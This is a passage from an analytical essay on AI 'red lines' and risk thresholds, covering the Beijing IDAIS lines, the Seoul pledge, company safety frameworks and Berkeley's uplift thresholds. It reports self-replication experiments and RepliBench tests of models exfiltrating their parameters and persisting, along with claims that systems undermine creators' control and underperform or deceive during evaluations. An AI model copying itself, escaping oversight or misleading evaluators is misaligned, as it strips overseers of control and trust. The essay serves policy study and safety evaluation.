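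The framework improves on the Beijing text in one important way, because it takes into account the setting in which people use a model and who might misuse it, as well as what the model can do. The same hacking skill matters more in a model that anybody can download than in one that a company serves to verified customers.

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), whose chief executive had signed in Beijing, applied this reasoning to open-weight models, meaning models with downloadable parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework. It recommends that developers of open-weight models set lower triggers for action, because nobody can recall these models after release.

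But when they discuss the risks of open release, they deliberately leave out loss of control, the category that includes replication. They say no substantial evidence shows that open release makes loss of control worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This seems too relaxed for replication, because an open-weight model's parameters are already on public servers, while a proprietary model would have to get its own parameters past its developer's security before it could run elsewhere.

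### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Replication is the best-tested of the five lines. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, then told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of its ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. In a 2025 follow-up, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

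These results are real but easy to overinterpret. The model's files were already on the machine, no security measures prevented copying, and the researchers had asked for the copy. Starting a second copy of a program is routine work for a system administrator, and here the program was the model. In defence of Pan and colleagues, the Beijing line is about what a system is "able" to do. It does not require intent or a breach of security.

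In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests the abilities a system would need to spread and survive without its developer. The system must obtain money and computing power, get its parameters out of the developer's control, install itself on new machines and keep running there. *RepliBench* tested five models on 20 families of tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

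If attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance per attempt to succeed at least once in ten attempts half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). An escaped system might not get ten attempts, and it would also have to complete the parts in sequence. With an 80% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 41% of the time. But the benchmark tested models from early 2025. That December, the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

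The Shanghai laboratory's report shows how much the result depends on the definition of replication. The laboratory tested 18 models up to July 2025 and defined replication as deploying a complete working copy onto *other* machines or clusters without human supervision. None crossed a red line. Most stayed in the green zone for replication. The rest, all in the yellow zone, were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Pan and colleagues, also in Shanghai, had declared two of the 18, a Llama and a Qwen model, past the red line on replication. Neither is a reasoning model, and within eight months the laboratory had put both in the green zone.

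The two groups could both be right about what they measured. They disagree about what counts as replication, and the word "copy" in the Beijing text fits either definition. The definition used by Pan and colleagues is closer to the text's literal meaning, while the stricter one is closer to the danger that worried the signatories.

Later tests have used harsher conditions. In February 2026, the Shanghai laboratory added a scenario with limited resources to version 1.5 of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). In August, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the indices on its risk monitor had risen severalfold as several models crossed a "key threshold".

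### The trouble with "improve"

A red line against self-improvement is harder to define than one against copying, which is a distinct event. Improvement happens continually in small steps, and AI developers already use AI to write code, so the line has to set a threshold somewhere in a gradual process. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. The interviewers had an optional question about a treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously, and mentioned the Beijing line where relevant.

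Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but participants were divided on red lines, and even those in favour saw problems. One problem was how to define them. Improving a compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, makes an AI system faster, and one participant asked in effect whether that counts. A researcher at a leading company expected getting people to verify compliance to be "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another company researcher feared that the world might give up useful progress to avoid a threshold such as automated AI research, then reach it and find it was "not that big of a deal".

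Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. This is sensible, but it does not quite replace a red line, because somebody still has to decide which reported figure calls for action, and choosing that figure in advance amounts to setting a red line.

Field and colleagues give the supporters less space than the critics, but the interviews support a decent case for the supporters' side. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep systems with advanced research skills increasingly for internal or government use, out of public view. In 17 interviews, the researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. If both are right, regulators who wait to see what happens will find out late, while a limit agreed beforehand at least doesn't depend on officials keeping up.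 One former company researcher, who worried about setting lines too early, also warned that lines set too late are "useless when you actually need them".

The study also used a milder definition than the Beijing scientists did. The team told participants that a red line is a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments if a system crosses it. That response could be an inspection, and the objection about lost progress is much weaker against an inspection than against a ban. The study was also small, with 25 participants. The team invited 182 people, found ten of the participants through contacts and recommendations, and used an AI model to help classify participants' positions.

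### Has any system crossed a line?

AI systems have crossed the replication line by Pan and colleagues' definition, but not by the Shanghai laboratory's as of July 2025. Whether they have crossed the self-improvement line depends on the approval clause. A laboratory whose models write the code for their successors stays within the Beijing line as long as people approve and assist each step, however fast the steps come. It would cross the line once human involvement became a formality, but outsiders could not tell when that happened.

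The Shanghai signatories of 2025 came close to declaring a breach of the deception line when they wrote that some systems can and do undermine their creators' control. But they did not claim that any system *consistently* misleads people, as the Beijing line requires. In the laboratory's tests that month, which included checks for deliberate underperformance during evaluation, most models were in the green zone for deception and some reasoning models were in the yellow.

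The strongest evidence that AI has crossed a red line comes from the IDAIS scientists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that they held their fifth meeting in London in April 2026, with Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang present. In the declaration, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, the signatories write that some AI systems can now carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Nine months earlier, the Shanghai laboratory had found that no model crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence.

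The cyberattack line has still not been crossed only if "autonomously" is read narrowly. That reading is possible because the declaration is mainly about criminals and terrorists who direct the systems. A later section covers OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold and an incident involving the model-hosting site Hugging Face, which raise the same question for a single developer.

AI systems also appear to have crossed the Beijing red line on weapons, or come close to it. That line forbade systems to "substantially" increase people's ability to design biological weapons. Two years later, the London signatories report that AI systems outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to pathogen design. They also cite controlled studies in which the systems gave "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with internet access alone. A biologist could reasonably argue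 that writing a protocol is not the hard part of making a weapon. The London declaration does not mention the earlier line.

Power seeking is the exception, since without a standard for "unduly" there is nothing to report.

No regulator has ruled on any of this because none is responsible for doing so. After Pan and colleagues announced that two models had crossed the replication line, both stayed available, and the Shanghai laboratory was testing them the following summer. The London declaration contains no red lines. Its signatories ask governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put them in a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They add that the delays are "not necessarily permanent".

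## The Seoul pledge to name intolerable risks

Two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen AI companies promised to set limits of their own. Britain and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This part of the pledge was unusually easy to check, because anyone could look on a company's website for a framework by the deadline.

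### What "unless adequately mitigated" allows

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give examples of intolerable situations. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

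Because of the qualifying phrase, the pledge does not prohibit any ability in itself. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to exist that gives substantial help in designing a biological weapon, but a Seoul signatory may train and sell one if it thinks its safeguards are good enough. The pledge contains no standard for "adequately". Home governments may help define the thresholds and test the models, but the companies decide whether to go ahead, and they do so "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough.

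The pledge also uses the word "threshold" in two senses. It first means the point at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, which makes it a trigger for adding them. A few lines later, the companies promise to keep the remaining risk below the same threshold, which makes it a ceiling. A risk threshold can be both, but a capability threshold can only be a trigger, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions doesn't change the model's underlying ability. Most of the companies that set thresholds chose capability thresholds, so they have said when they will add safeguards but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

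Finally, the companies reserved the right to change their approach to any part of the pledge, including the promise to stop, as long as they gave public reasons. This was sensible in 2024, when nobody knew how to test for most of these dangers. But this right also makes a breach very hard to prove, since a company about to cross its own threshold can move the threshold and explain why.

Some supporters recognised these limits. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the thresholds "red lines", but she too added the words "without adequate mitigation".

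### Sixteen signatures, ten frameworks

Three signatories had frameworks before the summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind released one shortly before Seoul. Most of the others that complied did so in 2025. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies' promises, reported on 19 February that year, just after the French summit, that most signatories had not met every part of the pledge. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them.

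By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and two from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes no framework from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. METR also does not count IBM's summary of its existing AI governance or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices. Zhipu co-wrote the open-weight framework of November 2026, two and a half years after signing, but that framework mainly offers recommendations to developers in general.

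Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. METR also recorded what each one contained, and its tables allow a stricter count of the sixteen:

- ten had published a framework;
- nine had stated conditions for halting a model's deployment;
- eight had set capability thresholds;
- six had stated conditions for halting development.

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. A year and a half after Seoul, fewer than half of the signatories had written down when they would stop building a model, although all sixteen had agreed to stop in the extreme case. Still, seven companies that had no framework before the summit had one afterwards, which is a larger documented change than followed the 2023 letters.

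### The thresholds that governments did not set

Governments made a weaker promise on 22 May. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds", a firmer commitment than the ministers signed.

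The ministers named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks, which were meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, for example by replicating "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing scientists had used a similar phrase in March. China's government took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, so the only Chinese commitment from Seoul was Zhipu's.

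The shared thresholds never appeared. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) found that nobody had published a single authoritative set, and described the thresholds governments had offered as vague or high-level. California and the EU now expect large developers to publish thresholds, but the developers still choose them.

### Five frameworks on biological weapons

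Biological weapons are the best subject for comparison because nearly every framework covers them. Zhipu had no framework of its own on METR's list, so the table instead uses one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models but did not sign the Seoul pledge. The wording for Google DeepMind and Meta comes from METR.

| Developer | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | *Known weapons:* significant help for people with basic technical training. *New weapons:* the model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. | *Known weapons:* maintain or improve current filters, access controls and security. *New weapons:* protections at least as strong, covering more uses. |
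| OpenAI, April 2025 | *High:* meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. *Critical:* help for experts in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or unaided completion of the whole process. | *High:* safeguards before release. *Critical:* halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale". | Security and deployment safeguards, with conditions for halting. |
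| Meta, 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario on Meta's list. | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk. |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | A yellow or red zone, depending on the model's abilities, its setting and who might misuse it. | *Yellow:* stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. *Red:* suspend development or deployment until "risks are adequately mitigated". |

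The triggers are fairly similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all distinguish between spreading known weapons to less skilled people and helping experts invent new ones. Google DeepMind's trigger is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure. The Shanghai laboratory's condition for lifting a suspension is worded almost the same as the Seoul phrase, even though the laboratory never signed the pledge.

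The responses differ much more. OpenAI, Meta and the Shanghai laboratory each describe a point at which work stops. Read literally, OpenAI's halt could end once the company had specified adequate safeguards, before anyone had built them, but another passage in its framework requires effective safeguards during development. Meta promises to stop if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so it could conclude that it had not reached the threshold if another company's model already made the same attack possible.

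Anthropic no longer promises to stop at either biological threshold. For models that could help create new weapons, it commits to protections as strong as those for models that could help create known weapons, but applied more widely. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter at that level, where a developer should show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause catastrophic harm with stolen parameters. Anthropic has therefore published its view of what adequate mitigation would require alongside a plan that does not guarantee it. This is more candid than most frameworks, and it shows how far the plan could fall short of the Seoul pledge.

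### How the promise to pause changed

OpenAI loosened its framework first. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but from April 2025 would consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. Part of this change was in the labels, since the 2023 ratings described the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas "High" now describes what a model can do without them.

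The clause on competitors was a more substantial change. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI wrote these conditions to prevent a "race to the bottom", but it decides for itself whether it has met them.

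OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it reported that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. A later section covers this case.

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted longer, but the company changed the terms around it. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", so reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model. It began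 applying that standard to a model the same month.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and the reasons are mostly good. For instance, it argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, so a theft by one of a few employees would make little difference. But Anthropic revised a requirement in the month when it first had to meet it, so it can't expect outsiders to assume the timing was a coincidence.

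Throughout, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 revision ended that unilateral commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change besides the argument about careless competitors.

The first reason was that Anthropic's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that governments had turned to competitiveness and growth, when Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act. The third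 was that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards that Anthropic's highest levels required. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The third reason matters most. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests or leave a wider margin, and slow government action does not make a model safer. But if nobody can build the required safeguards, a company that promises to wait for them has promised to stop indefinitely while others continue. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, and it deserves credit for refusing to do so. However, the Seoul pledge covers the situation in which safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. It calls this "the extreme" and commits the company to stop. Anthropic changed its promise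 before it was tested.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the general promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do:

- If it has clear evidence that it leads the field, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.
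- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has not committed to any delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where these clauses do not apply.

The two commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model could reach the threshold for new biological weapons but not the one for automating AI research, in which case neither commitment would apply, however far ahead Anthropic was.

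Anthropic's research threshold changed in July 2026. A dramatic speed-up from AI tools no longer meets the part of the definition about the pace of progress if other factors slow the field down and overall progress stays constant. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in that case. A model can still cross the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

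GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, said the loss of the commitment to slow down or stop was one of his reasons for doubting what Anthropic stands for. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made, including aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying its model Mythos.

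Amodei's list is evidence that a company can act carefully without a binding promise. Under the new system, Anthropic also published a long *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and in October it met one of its non-binding public goals about three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds weaknesses in its biological-weapon filters at least as well as participants in its bug bounty programme, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded itself. Outsiders also cannot rely on voluntary restraint as they can on a promise, because they learn about it only after the company has decided.

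### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025, shortly before Anthropic rewrote its own. The team works at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. They turned standard practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored each company on each one, giving 780 scores with supporting quotations.

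Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
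| Analysis and evaluation (measuring risks and setting limits) | 17% | 39% |

The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. For analysis, by contrast, even the highest scores were low, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do it well.

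In the Seoul pledge, companies promised to say which risks would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues looked for each company's risk tolerance, which is in effect a risk threshold, and every company scored below 25% on this measure. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. On this evidence, none had kept the promise in a way others could check. Many also wrote that they "may consider" pausing, which does not commit them to do so.

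The team graded documents, so these percentages don't measure whether a company follows its policy or has good practices that the policy leaves out. Scoring involved judgement, and the criteria reward the presence of a commitment more than its quality. The benchmark also came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so SaferAI was measuring companies against a standard it had helped to write. A different standard would change the totals but probably not the finding on risk tolerance, because anyone can check whether the frameworks give a number.

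### Marginal risk and total risk

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1%, and every company follows a rule that a new model may raise the current risk by no more than a tenth. The first release could bring the risk to 1.1%, the second to 1.21%, and the tenth to about 2.6%, with every company following the rule. If the companies had measured against the original 1%, the second release would have broken the limit.

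Total risk can also grow when each company's marginal risk is zero. Suppose two companies sell models without safeguards, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, because attackers would use the other one. Neither company's assessment would show that the two models together have tripled the chance of an attack.

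The argument for using marginal risk starts from the same example. A company that withdraws its model loses customers and money for safety research, and the public is no safer. If the withdrawal also strengthens a more careless competitor, the public may be worse off. Assessing biological risk requires some baseline, so the important question is whether that baseline changes. For their biological triggers, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the best models of 2023. These baselines stay the same no matter how many dangerous models competitors release. The companies consider competitors later, when deciding how strong their safeguards must be or whether to go ahead.

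Anthropic has rules meant to keep that later step visible. In its risk reports, the company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. When the industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

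These rules should keep total risk from rising unnoticed, at least at Anthropic, but it can still rise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations in other fields usually decide first how much risk is acceptable, then reduce the risk until it meets that standard. Anthropic's rules require the company to disclose when total risk is high and to justify adding to it, but they set no level at which adding more could no longer be justified.

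## Berkeley's numerical thresholds for intolerable risk

Deepika Raman and four colleagues at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to name such levels. They wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* to help companies and governments do what they had promised in Seoul. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final version early in 2025. The draft covered only abilities that a malicious user might exploit. After a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society, the team added harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination and mass unemployment.

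Under the Seoul pledge, a severe risk is acceptable once a company has adequately mitigated it, but Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users can get past virtually all safeguards by jailbreaking the model or training it further. Crossing a threshold for biological weapons might halt development or release, while crossing one for misinformation might only keep a model out of sensitive uses such as health care.

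### Eight categories and two numbers

The table keeps close to the paper's wording. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Category | A model crosses the threshold if it... | Number or description? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | is "substantially more useful" than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals for planning and carrying out an attack | Number: a gain of 25 points, or half the gap between novice and expert |
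| Cyberattacks | can assist in creating novel or highly sophisticated attacks; shifts attackers' methods faster than defences develop; or exposes previously unaffected targets, significantly changing the threat landscape | Description |
| Autonomy | does open-ended machine-learning work that contributes to critical steps in improving models; is "capable of self-replication or self-exfiltration"; could help develop lethal autonomous weapons; or "substantially accelerates" research in AI, robotics or other sensitive fields | Description |
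| Persuasion and manipulation | helps fraudsters obtain sensitive information or clone identities better than existing techniques do; or produces misinformation "causing immediate severe harms" that faster spread could worsen | Description |
| Deception | can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety | Description, with a provisional number: 60% accuracy in telling tests from real use |
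| Toxicity | complies with requests for illegal toxic content; or has output "strongly linked to, or responsible for" large-scale violence or human rights violations | Description |
| Discrimination | exceeds acceptable industry standards on measures of bias and causes a substantial disparity in outcomes | Description, with a rule of thumb: a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between groups usually indicates little disparity |
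| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without adequate measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to subsist | Description |

Most of these descriptions would fail the paper's own test that different evaluators should reach the same verdict. For example, two economists could easily disagree about what counts as a substantial number of jobs. The team knows this and offers some sentences with blanks for others to fill in. In one, misinformation becomes intolerable when its reach grows by "x%" and engagement passes "y%".

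Some of the descriptions also seem inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The team writes that if self-replication is a red line, the threshold should come several levels earlier, but the table of recommendations sets it at the ability to self-replicate. Two open-weight models had crossed that threshold before the paper's final version appeared, according to the test that Pan and colleagues used at Fudan University. On a literal reading, a chatbot crosses the toxicity threshold the first time it complies with an illegal request. Since the team considers virtually all safeguards unreliable, it would presumably have to count most chatbots as already over that threshold.

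### What a gain of 25 points means

The CBRN threshold is the most developed. To measure uplift, researchers give two groups the same task, such as writing a plan for a fictitious attack. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and the model. Experts then score the results, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. A model crosses Berkeley's threshold if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

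- raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
- brings non-experts at least halfway to the level of human experts, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task unaided and 35% complete it with the model. The gain is 25 points, so the model has just reached the threshold. If experts succeed 60% of the time, the model has also brought novices exactly halfway from their unaided rate to the experts' rate. If experts succeed 90% of the time, halfway would be 50%, so the model would meet only the 25-point threshold.

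The rules use absolute gains. A rise from 2% to 7% makes success three and a half times as likely, as does the rise from 10% to 35%, but the first is a gain of only 5 percentage points, which is too small to meet any of the thresholds.

Raman and colleagues chose 25 points to mark a "substantial" increase, which they place between a merely detectable increase and a severe one. They did not want to set the limit at any detectable increase because that would give developers a reason not to look very hard. They compared the upper end with Anthropic's policy, which at that time set a "yellow line" at a 25-point gain in accuracy and a "red line" at the point where a non-expert reaches expert level. Berkeley's threshold for intolerable risk is therefore the same size as Anthropic's yellow line.

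The distance between the two lines is the safety margin, which allows for measurement errors and abilities that testers miss. It matters most for open-weight models, which other people can improve after release. The team would also set limits earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, since a software patch is usually quicker and cheaper than a physical defence against a pathogen.

These are sensible reasons for having a margin, but they do not explain why the figure should be 25. Raman and colleagues based it on a judgement about the word "substantial" and a comparison with one company's warning level. They did not derive it from a number of deaths that society would accept, so they would have trouble answering someone who preferred 15 or 40.

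The choice of baseline is easier to defend. The team compares models mainly with internet searches, and suggests adding specialist textbooks and unpublished technical documents when the imagined attacker is already skilled. It rejects using only other AI models as the baseline, which would then rise with every release.

### From uplift to risk

To turn an uplift figure into a risk, someone also has to estimate how many people will try and how much harm each success will do. Suppose that completing the invented task amounts to carrying out a whole attack, so that each attempt is 25 points likelier to succeed with the model. The extra deaths to expect each year are the number of attempts × 0.25 × the deaths per success:

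| Attempts per year | 10 deaths per success | 1,000 deaths per success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The uplift is the same in all four cases, but the risk differs by a factor of 10,000. The model may also change the number of attempts. If four people a year would have tried without the model, they would have succeeded 0.4 times on average. With the model, the same four would succeed 1.4 times, so it adds one success. If the model also leads four more people to try, the eight would succeed 2.8 times, which is 2.4 more than without the model.

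The 25-point rule has a more serious weakness because attacks have several stages. Suppose an attack has four stages and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A model that raises each of those chances to 34% stays just under the limit at every stage, but it raises the overall chance to 1.3%, about 134 times what it was. The overall gain of 1.3 percentage points is also far below 25. The halfway rule would catch this model only if experts completed no more than 58% of attempts at some stage. Berkeley's threshold is meant to be conservative, but it may not be conservative for long and difficult attacks.

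Raman and colleagues accept that thresholds should ideally include estimates of likelihood. They write that expert knowledge in a novice's hands might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of getting the materials. They relied on uplift because estimates of likelihood are so poor. For example, they cite a Gryphon Scientific study that estimated a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and even that range was heavily disputed.

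Other researchers have tried to make the conversion anyway. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti (2025), uses historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts based on similar events to work out how a 10-point rise in the share of capable science and engineering undergraduates would change the overall risk of bioterrorism. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. It finds that AI affects all four, and that none accounts for most of the added risk. If the same is true of biology, an uplift study measures only one of the ways a model makes attacks more harmful.

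### Small trials and stand-ins for attackers

Uplift studies are expensive, so they tend to be small. If the invented trial had 20 people in each group, scores of 10% and 35% would mean two successes in one group and seven in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from roughly zero to 50 points, so researchers could not tell whether the true gain was above or below the 25-point threshold. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold. That is reasonable but costly, because showing that a model with a true gain of 15 points is safely below 25 would typically require more than 100 people in each group.

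They also let developers compare either the average gain or the upper end of the interval with the threshold. In a trial of 20 people per group, a developer using the average could clear a model with a measured gain of 20 points, although the true gain might well be 40.

The trials published since then show how hard this is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone. It was too small to produce statistically significant results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core workflow, which was not significantly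 different from the group without it. For a typical single task, the best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would be a reduction, to 2.62 times.

These models were clearly below Berkeley's threshold on the full workflow, because a group in which 5.2% succeed cannot have gained more than 5.2 percentage points. The results were very different in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested novices on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, which is well past halfway to expert performance. If these problems count as a stage of an attack, and if the gains exceeded 10 points, models had already crossed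 the threshold for CBRN weapons.

Both results can be right, because someone can know what to do without being able to do it in a laboratory. But Berkeley's rules apply to "any relevant CBRN attack stage", so whether a model crosses a threshold depends on what evaluators count as a stage. Raman and colleagues don't specify this, so someone would have to decide it before testing a model.

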